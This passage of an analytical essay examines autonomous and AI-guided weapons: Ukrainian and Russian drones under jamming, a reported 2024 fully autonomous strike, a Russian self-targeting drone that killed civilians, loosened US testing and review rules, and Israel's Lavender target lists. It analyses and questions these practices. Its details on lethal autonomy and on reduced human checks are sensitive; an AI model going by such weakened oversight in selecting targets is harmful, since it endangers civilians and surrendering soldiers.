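Nuclear forces are almost never tested in combat, but Ukraine and Russia have tried out new weapons on each other every day since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. They are also useful to compare because both armies face heavy jamming, have lost enormous numbers of soldiers, and depend on drones, but only Ukraine has had to fear for its existence. If danger makes forces accept more risk from autonomy, Ukraine should have accepted more than Russia, and the most when the war was going worst for it.

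### How jamming gave software the pilot's work

Most of the drones at the front are small quadcopters carrying explosives. A pilot steers each one by radio while watching video from its camera, then crashes it into the target. The radio link is the weak point because a jammer can broadcast powerful noise on the drone's frequencies, drowning out the pilot's commands, the video, or the satellite signals used to locate the drone.

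Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS paper, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone just before it hits. Larger ones run off big generators and cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds can make a fast vehicle very hard to hit even without jamming.

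Navigation is the easiest part of the pilot's job to automate. When the pilot sees the signal weakening, VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The long-range drones that Ukraine sends against Russian refineries need more than this because they must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres deep. Their computers compare the camera's view with stored satellite images and follow a route of more than 1,000 points.

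When navigation software fails, the drone usually gets lost. The American company Skydio's camera-based navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because from higher up the cameras could not pick out enough features on the ground. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres. The main harm from a lost drone is the waste of the drone, though its explosives still land wherever it comes down.

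For the final approach, the pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch, and the software locks on and flies the drone into it. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the software covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, so a pilot can often lock on from outside the reach of a small jammer. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for 50 to 100 dollars. The usual failure is imprecision, since the drone hits the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. A less visible danger is that if jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on, nobody can call the drone off when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

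Searching for a target is the hardest task to automate. The drone flies to an area and looks for anything that resembles what its makers trained it to recognise. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys, and fog, snow, darkness and city streets also make recognition less reliable. One Ukrainian kit, made by ZIR System, can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. This is useful because soldiers often travel in ordinary vehicles, but the software cannot detect who is inside. A pilot may not know either, but can follow the vehicle for a minute and see who gets out.

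Companies do not always automate these parts in order of difficulty. The Fourth Law started with the final approach and planned to add automatic bombing, then the search for targets, and finally navigation without satellites. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Jamming raised G in the inequality G > k × R, as in the earlier drone example. R rises only a little while a person still chooses the target, so an army that adopts navigation and guidance software has not necessarily become more tolerant of risk. Letting software search for targets raises R more, because the software can then choose to attack the wrong people.

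### Hit rates, and who supplied them

According to Bondar's report, drones with autonomous guidance hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones. This often let Ukrainian forces destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial that gave the same crews the same targets. The figures may be right, but everyone who supplied them had some reason to prefer high ones. The manufacturers want to sell their products. The government wants foreign money and technology, and has promoted the war as a place to test weapons. Bondar is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, as Nover notes in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

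The choice of comparison also makes the software look more effective. According to the same report, highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help. A drone that hits 75 per cent of the time hits five times as often as a pilot who manages 15 per cent, but less than twice as often as one who manages 40. The main benefit may therefore be that a beginner can do better than an expert. A "hit" also means landing within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, which may damage a tank without destroying it.

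Guidance would still be worth buying if it worked much less well than the report claims. If a 500-dollar drone hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about 3,300 dollars. If a 100-dollar module raised the rate to only 40 per cent, roughly half what the report claims, each hit would cost 1,500 dollars, so even an army that was winning comfortably would buy it.

Ukraine was slow to buy AI-guided drones in quantity. In 2024, when it was retreating in the east, it began purchasing 10,000 of them, about 0.5 per cent of a total of nearly two million drones. A force ready to try anything would probably have started with a larger share. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, but the government had published no target, and the estimate doesn't show how many were delivered.

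Ukraine also kept testing. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe reported that the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, had tested seven companies' modules for guiding drones onto moving ground targets. Six passed, and the ministry recommended them for purchase.

The evidence is weaker for interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* credits them with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills and success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. UNITED24 Media has links to the Ukrainian government and an interest in good news about Ukrainian weapons. The 95% figure is also a best result, and without a rate for interceptors that lack AI, it can't show how much the software adds.

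Interception is the easiest use of autonomy to justify, because the target usually has nobody in it, there is little time to react, and a mistake often destroys only a cheap friendly drone. The Patriot crews of 2003 had similar reasons to trust their machine, but thousands of crewed aircraft were flying in the same airspace. Few crewed aircraft fly low over the front in Ukraine.

### The 2024 trial near Bakhmut

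In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier without human control. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the drones. He said ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator and no video sent back. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him saying "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

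Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the trial. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in reporting success, since he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people "only at the last step", according to an earlier article in Small Wars Journal (2026). But if he had invented a result to impress customers, he could have chosen a better one than ten drones hitting about three targets. That is well below the rate Bondar reports for drones whose pilots choose the target, though ten drones are too few to prove much and the inspection may have missed some hits.

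The trial relied on its location for safety. Software that attacks everything it sees does not need to tell soldiers from civilians if only enemy soldiers are there. But if anyone else had been there, such as a resident who had refused to leave, a medic or a lost Ukrainian patrol, the software would have treated them as a target, and no one could have intervened.

The timing fits gambling for resurrection. Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar, and Ukraine was short of soldiers and shells after months of delay in American aid. But Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial, although Russia kept advancing long afterwards, and this fits less well. Perhaps the drones did not work well enough, or perhaps someone told him to stop. Either would be an ordinary reason for caution that applied even while Ukraine was still in serious danger.

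### Ukraine's rule on human approval

In August 2026 the defence ministry's rules still prohibited fully autonomous operation and required a person to verify the target in the final stages of an attack, according to UNITED24 Media. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, had described the same principle to Reuters two months earlier, in an interview that AsiaOne reprinted as *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). The rule probably means that a person must approve the target, after which software may fly the drone into it. Small Wars Journal describes it as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception, which cannot be literally true because the ministry recommends software for that stage.

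Ukraine's ban on full autonomy is weaker than it sounds. UNITED24 Media reports that the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and Bondar found in 2025 that no Ukrainian law or policy defined them. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, described a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Those strikes are hard to reconcile with the ban, unless the ministry treats trials as an exception.

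It is unclear whether the rule has changed since August. In September Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, warned on the news site 24 Канал about losing control of military AI. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Both men sounded worried about autonomy, but neither warning is a rule.

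Crews could also ignore the rule without changing their equipment. In March 2026 soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It can pick out a target and guide itself there with or without a pilot, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. The crew therefore decides whether to keep a human in the loop.

Even a crew that obeys a requirement for human approval may not be checking much. One user of an AI guidance system told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that it was "super" because the software could detect a target from a kilometre away that the pilot might not see at all. A pilot who approves a target without seeing it is relying on a square that the software has drawn on the screen. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the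 loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine.

Hoskins is right about the pressure, which is automation bias, but he overstates his case. Human approval may catch only the most obvious mistakes, though those include some of the worst. A pilot watching video can still refuse to hit what is clearly an ambulance, but nobody could do that with the drones in the 2024 trial.

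Outsiders cannot tell how often people refuse. Marina Miron, who researches military AI at King's College London, says that both sides claim to leave decisions to commanders, but that it is impossible to find out how far this is true. She made the point in an Al Jazeera article carried by Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026).

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

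Russia has gone at least as far as Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets. A year later Ukrainians began finding similar technology in the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. By early July 2026 Russia was using AI-guided Molniyas in large numbers over the southern city of Zaporizhzhia, according to *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026).

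On 6 July one of them exploded at a petrol station in the city and killed the student Tetiana Bubynets and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no one was controlling the drone. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. It also contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. One was unencrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain and the kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

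The evidence is good but incomplete. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The experts were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as frightening and lawless. But it is easy to check whether a drone has an antenna, and before the attack investigators had already found one with a camera and a computer but no antenna.

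The experts believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that its software then selects what to hit there, such as a propane tank. If they are right, a person decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone was less autonomous than the headlines suggest.

CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the AI-guided Russian drone that killed three civilians hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments. Some of the other drones failed to explode. Either the software or the flying had failed, but reaching the target might have been worse, since a burning propane tank could have killed more people than the fragments did. The strike is therefore poor evidence of what happens when software mistakes civilians for soldiers, and a remote pilot with the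 same orders could have killed the same three people.

Russia and Ukraine do not bear the same risk when they use unreliable drones. A Russian commander who sends one over a Ukrainian city endangers hardly anyone on the Russian side, while a Ukrainian commander who tests one over Crimea endangers people whom Ukraine regards as its own citizens. Meduza found no reports of deaths from the Ukrainian tests, but people outside the occupied peninsula would have trouble learning of any.

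Errors against friendly troops would be even harder to establish. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone with little or no data link may leave no video and no operator's log. If one killed soldiers on its own side, their comrades would find fragments and might well blame the enemy. The absence of friendly-fire reports is therefore weak evidence that it has not happened.

### Jamming, pilots or fear of defeat?

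The order of events counts against the idea that fear of defeat has driven the development of autonomy in this war. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both sides had been working on drones with machine vision, which lets software interpret the camera's picture, since at least mid-2023. They then moved towards full autonomy at roughly the same pace, although their fortunes in the war differed.

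| When | How the war was going | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Ukraine was attacking, with little success | Work on machine vision | Work on machine vision |
| Mid-2024 | Russia was advancing in the east | One reported trial with no human control | Further work on machine vision |
| Mid-2025 | Russia was still advancing slowly | Guidance spreading, with people choosing targets | The V2U, reportedly choosing its own targets |
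| Summer 2026 | The war had tilted towards Ukraine | Tests of a self-targeting drone in Crimea | Self-targeting Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia |

Ukraine was testing its self-targeting drone in Crimea when it had less reason to fear defeat than in 2024. Kramer describes the war as having tilted in Ukraine's favour by July 2026. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) that Ukrainian strikes were wearing down already overstretched Russian air defences. In August, Brovdi described the strikes on Crimea as the opening phase of a larger campaign (AP, *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*, 2026). He complained that allied money was arriving too slowly, and he did not sound like a commander who expected to lose.

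If Ukrainian intelligence was right about the V2U, Russia was already using self-targeting drones while it was gaining ground, a year before it sent them over Zaporizhzhia. This weakens the reverse argument, that Russia sent them there because it was now the side doing badly. In support of that argument, President Putin may fear defeat more than his country needs to, as the model of Goemans and Fey would suggest.

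Jamming is a better explanation, at least for the earlier stages. It affected both armies at once, and both responded with similar software. It explains navigation and the final approach very well, since jamming interrupts those parts of a flight. It explains the automatic search less well, because a pilot who can lock on from a kilometre away does not need the drone to choose a target when a small jammer protects only the last 300 metres.

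Armies can also counter jamming without AI. Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* describes drones, seen at a Ukrainian arms exhibition in 2026, that trail a spool of fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed and control of the drone. Cable can snag and limits how far a drone can fly, and armies that buy both cable and software choose between them for particular jobs. Because cable was available, jamming alone did not force anyone to take people out of the decision.

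A drone that doesn't use radio can also be harder to detect, because many drone detectors work by picking up transmissions. Zakharchenko reports that the new Molniyas may evade these detectors. Without a radio link, a drone has to find its target without an operator's help. Russia would want drones that are harder to detect whether or not anyone was jamming them, and whether it was winning or losing.

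The shortage of people matters most on the Ukrainian side. Bondar calls replacing soldiers with machines "an existential necessity" for an army that the Russians greatly outnumber. Guidance software cuts the training a drone pilot needs to between half an hour and a day. It also reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, so a crew can destroy ten targets in at most 20 flights instead of at least 80. If the crew also no longer had to search for targets, it could launch one drone after another, as Russia appears to do with its waves of Molniyas.

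A shortage of soldiers and fear of defeat are hard to separate in Ukraine, because running out of soldiers is the main way it might lose. A general who is short of soldiers should want labour-saving automation even when the war is going well, while one who accepts its risks to avoid defeat should lose interest as prospects improve. Ukrainian interest has grown. "That is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers," Fedorov told Kramer in July, and a government has reason to want that in any war.

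The simplest explanation for the most recent step is that it became possible. In March 2025 Bondar wrote that fully autonomous systems had not reached the battlefield mainly because the technology was not good enough. By 2026 a computer costing a few hundred dollars could apparently run a crude version of one. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks that hundreds or thousands of such drones could be operating on one battlefield within a few years. Both armies wanted them because of jamming and the shortage of soldiers, and they arrived once computing was cheap enough. Fear of defeat may account for the 2024 trial, but other causes can explain nearly everything else.

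Some Ukrainian commanders reacted to danger by keeping to familiar methods, as threat rigidity would predict. Generals called Fedorov's ideas naïve, and in the spring of 2026 a Ukrainian unit lost four armoured vehicles in an old-fashioned assault near Pokrovsk. But some brigades in the same army took up exploding drones early in the war and welcomed a minister who understood them. Danger can produce both reactions at once in a force of about a million people.

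Ukraine's biggest gamble may be its spending on drones at the expense of older weapons, rather than its use of autonomy. Fedorov said that as minister he had raised the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 per cent. He regarded spending on artillery shells and tank repairs as waste, because drones now dominate a zone wider than a gun's range. This looks like Kuo's overcommitted army, which gives up old capabilities to pay for new ones, except that Ukrainian drones have been used in combat for years. If Russia found a reliable way to stop them, Ukraine would have fewer shells to fall back on, even if people had carefully approved each target.

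### Survival and the laws of war

Some people think that a country fighting for its existence should not have to worry about such rules. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," Hoskins told UNITED24 Media, adding that international law will always clash with this to some extent. Hoskins is predicting what states will do more than defending it. A moral defence needs the further claim that if Ukraine loses, millions of people face occupation, so a weapon that kills some civilians by mistake could still save many more by preventing defeat.

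The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, holds that the laws of war do not relax for a country in danger. They bind the victim of an invasion and the invader equally. If survival were an excuse, both sides would use it, since Putin has also described this war as a matter of Russia's survival. A state that claims a further exemption because it is desperate is counting its need twice, because the law already allows for military necessity. It permits an attack that will kill civilians if their deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

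Supporters of the survival view have one respectable legal precedent. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The precedent is narrow because the court was declining to answer a question about nuclear weapons, and in the same opinion it insisted that states must never make civilians the object of attack.

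The two camps disagree less about drones than they seem to, because no treaty requires a person to approve each strike. According to Small Wars Journal, the law does require human judgment about who is a lawful target and how much harm is acceptable. But a commander could exercise some of that judgment before launch, by choosing an area with no civilians in it and limiting how long the drone can search. Since 2021 the Red Cross has asked states to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users cannot predict. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told UNITED24 Media that clarity is plainly needed.

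In September 2026 УНН reported that a draft of United Nations rules no longer required a human to check the target before a strike, and its headline blamed the United States and Russia. If states adopted that draft, Ukraine's own rule would be stricter than the international one, even though Ukraine has the best excuse for a looser rule.

Surrender is a harder problem for those who would let a force's need to survive decide how much risk from AI it accepts. The law forbids killing a soldier who is clearly giving up. Bondar's report opens with a captured Russian who said he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A pilot watching a video feed can recognise raised hands and hold fire, but a drone set to kill everything it sees would kill a soldier who was surrendering. Because the drone would be working as its makers intended, more testing would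 not prevent this.

Fedorov avoids the dilemma by disputing the danger. "The risks are not as high as you think," he told Kramer, and his aides said that the technology was mostly identifying equipment, not soldiers. He is claiming that R in the inequality is low, not that Ukraine should accept a high R. Ukraine could support that claim by publishing the results of the Crimean tests, including how often the drone chose the wrong target, but until it does, his assurance is no better evidence than a manufacturer's.

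The survival argument also works only if taking people out of the decision makes a real difference to survival. Guidance that leaves the choice of target to a pilot already seems to bring most of the gain in hit rates, and the laws of war allow it. The only reported result from taking the pilot out of that choice is about three hits from ten drones. On that evidence, Ukraine gave up little by keeping its rule. That could change. Tsvok expects AI systems eventually to work so fast that a person in the loop slows them down. If Russia's drones reached that point first, a Ukrainian commander would lose soldiers by waiting for a pilot's approval.

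## The United States and Israel, neither close to military defeat

Ukraine kept its rule on human approval while fighting for its existence. If countries in much less danger have loosened their standards for military AI, then a force can accept more risk without losing. The United States and Israel are the obvious countries to check, because no country comes close to defeating the United States and Hamas never had the means to defeat the Israeli army. The American evidence is mostly about rules, offices and contracts, while the Israeli evidence is about how officers used a particular tool in a war.

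### Wartime standards for a country in the lead

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race in which the United States already had a lead, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He didn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

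Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules. He set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war".

The sentence about speed could be a claim about G in the inequality G > k × R, since delay is a disadvantage in any race. The instruction to treat risk as if at war is closer to an order to lower k. American forces fought in Venezuela and Iran around this time, but neither country could have defeated the United States. Hegseth asked for wartime standards without suggesting that the United States was losing.

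Much of the strategy has little to do with weapons. Its seven main projects include office software and chatbots for the department's three million staff, as well as AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks. The 30-day target suits some of these projects better than others. Suppose a company releases a new model every 90 days and a full test takes 60. A force that puts each model into service after 30 days gets it a month sooner, but spends a third of its time using a model that is still being tested. That risk may be acceptable for drafting letters but far too high for choosing targets.

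President Donald Trump set a more balanced policy in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The January memo is therefore only part of American policy, though it is the plainest official statement that speed should come first.

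### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Pentagon had already cut the office that would notice many of the resulting faults. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 94 people. Hegseth justified the cut by saying that redundant work in the office was affecting the department's ability to get the best systems to its forces quickly (Military Times, 2025).

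A year later, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more programmes to watch, sometimes in fields they did not know. Staff told the auditors that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

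Military Times (2026) reports that one of the gaps was in electronic warfare. Losing expertise in that field is unfortunate because jamming made drone software so valuable in Ukraine. The number of programmes the office oversees also fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after holding roughly steady since 2021. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, so the fall does not mean that 92 weapons escaped scrutiny. Even with fewer programmes to oversee, the number per employee rose from about 2.8 to about 3.8.

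A smaller office makes R harder to know, but it does not make any weapon less reliable, and the armed services still run their own tests. The staff also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some tests. A department that skips tests may take more risk than it meant to, which is closer to the overconfidence of peacetime forces than to a deliberate gamble. However, Hegseth did choose to know less, as the Osprey's managers had done when they left tests unfinished.

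### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

Directive 3000.09, which sets the main American rules on autonomous weapons, allows standards to fall under pressure. Three officials carry out each of the two stages of its senior review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both stages, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

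Before development, the officials have to verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request instructions if it can't. Before fielding, they look for realistic tests that account for enemy interference, and for proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it acts in unintended ways.

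The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, as well as supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects. Patriot's missile defence would presumably be exempt, even though it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the review (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

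Any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for the waiver on grounds of urgent military need, which the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a loophole, but it applies only to the senior review. A separate section of the directive requires rigorous testing, and the waiver does not mention that section, so a weapon that skipped the review should still be tested. However, the results would not be checked by senior people who did not build the weapon.

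Urgent need is also much broader than defeat. A winning army preparing an offensive could claim it, and so could a navy at peace that had just learned of a rival's new weapon. American policy therefore links risk to almost any kind of pressure.

The recent law on waivers gives Congress a way to find out which kind. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days, giving its reasons, describing the weapon and estimating how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. If an official wrote that jamming had left no other way to hit a target, that would suggest a larger G. If the Pentagon accepted a higher failure rate for a job that existing weapons could still do, that would suggest a lower k.

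The rules may have changed since the summer. In March, a Congressional Research Service primer (2026) still described the same review and waiver. In his June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. It is unclear whether a new version is in force. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the current policy may be secret.

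Hegseth's January memo may offer another way around the senior review. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that, like this review, do not come from a statute. But the directive reserves the decision to waive the review for the Deputy Secretary, so the board may not have that power in practice. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an attempt to put limits on military AI into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into statute, so the board could not waive them.

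Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first. This repeats his argument from effectiveness, but it is less reassuring because the Pentagon had just halved the staff of the office that oversees reliability tests.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, an American company that supplies the Pentagon, also objected to fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI models were not reliable enough for them. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". The company refused to allow its use for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions, according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026).

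Anthropic did not give way. The Pentagon designated it a risk to the defence supply chain, and the company sued. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). She found little to suggest that the company might sabotage its own model (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal, and that Anthropic was fighting a second designation under another law. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

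A department can demand the right to do something without planning to do it, so the dispute does not prove that the Pentagon wanted to put unreliable AI in charge of weapons. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments and their officers answer for the use of force, so a company nobody elected should not be able to veto a lawful use. Bondar and Mande of CSIS similarly argue that the government should own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect itself from the decisions of chief executives. Lin's ruling was about retaliation and did not decide whether Claude would be safe in a weapon.

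The dispute does show that the Pentagon would not let a supplier's judgment of R limit its choices. Hegseth's January memo had already called for contracts permitting "any lawful use". Using a system that fails too often can still be lawful, so that standard leaves the department to judge reliability through its own tests.

A department in the middle of a war may also find a supplier it distrusts too useful to drop. NOTUS reported that Claude had helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly break its policies, but they can keep such a company for up to a year for reasons that include "operational imperatives".

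### Israel's target lists

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Much of what is publicly known about Israel's use of AI in the war that followed comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their accounts in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, both very critical of Israeli policy towards the Palestinians.

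The officers described a program called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It used surveillance data and gave higher scores to people whose habits resembled those of known militants. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A second program alerted officers when a marked person had gone home, and the air force often bombed the house with the family inside.

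The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand. It found that roughly 90 per cent were correct and gave general approval for using the lists. The people wrongly listed included police officers, civil defence workers, and people who shared a name with a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. After the approval, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

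The army approved Lavender's lists knowing roughly how often the system was wrong, so it was not overconfident in the way that the testers of the missile-recognition software were. If it checked 300 names and found 30 errors, it could be fairly sure that the true rate was between about 7 and 13 per cent. Because its error rate was known this closely, Lavender did not even count as an immature system. On a list of 37,000, an error rate of 10 per cent means about 3,700 people marked for death by mistake.

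Checking the names properly would not have taken very long. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, which a hundred analysts could work in a little over nine weeks, far less time than the war has lasted. But the officers said their superiors kept demanding more targets, and an army that wants to bomb hundreds of places a day will not wait nine weeks for analysts to check the names.

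The officers also said that in the early weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported a similar limit in December 2024, based on military records and interviews with soldiers and officials. Within hours of the attack, the high command had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had usually been zero and had rarely gone above five.

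The army denies much of this. It said in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently, and that it weighs likely civilian harm before each strike. It later acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but maintained that the rules were lawful.

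These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If a program combines intelligence and gives each person a score, one officer could call it a database and another could call it a list of people to kill. The army may also have required an independent examination that its officers did not have time to carry out. Six anonymous officers cannot show how every unit behaved, but their accounts carry some weight because they described practices that reflected badly on themselves.

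In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named militants made up about 17 per cent of the dead. The army said the figures were wrong. The true share of militants was probably higher, because the army will have killed some whose names it never learned. The figures also cover every kind of attack, so they cannot show how many people died because of Lavender.

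### Bad names and loose rules

Lavender's mistakes and the civilian death toll should be considered separately, though critics often treat them as a single problem. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on people from a list, ten of whom are not militants, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, 500 of them bystanders and ten listed by mistake. If the list had left out those ten, the army would have carried out 90 strikes and killed 450 civilians.

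| Civilians killed | Five bystanders per strike | One bystander per strike |
|---|---|---|
| One name in ten is wrong | 510 | 110 |
| Every name is right | 450 | 90 |

In this example, perfecting the software would save 60 people, while a stricter limit on bystander deaths would save 400. Most of the deaths would not count as reliability risk, because the system would have done what its users wanted. An army with the same rules and a handwritten list of targets would have killed as many people per strike.

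Without Lavender, though, the army would have needed much longer to write the list. In earlier wars it had marked mainly senior commanders for attack at home, partly because it takes time to investigate a person and find where they live. If analysts could have found only ten junior militants by hand, about 50 bystanders would have died under the same rules instead of 500. Lavender did the most harm by giving the army thousands of people to whom it could apply the new limits.

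Israel's rules also provide evidence about k, which is normally hard to observe. The army raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for a target of the same rank. A rise in G could explain this, if killing a junior militant had become more valuable. But the officers said that the army preferred to use cheap unguided bombs on such people because it did not want to waste expensive ones. An army that will kill 15 bystanders to reach someone it considers not worth an expensive bomb is giving those bystanders very little weight. The best defence of the policy is that Israel wanted to destroy Hamas as an organisation, and that killing thousands of junior members might be worth more than the sum of the individual deaths.

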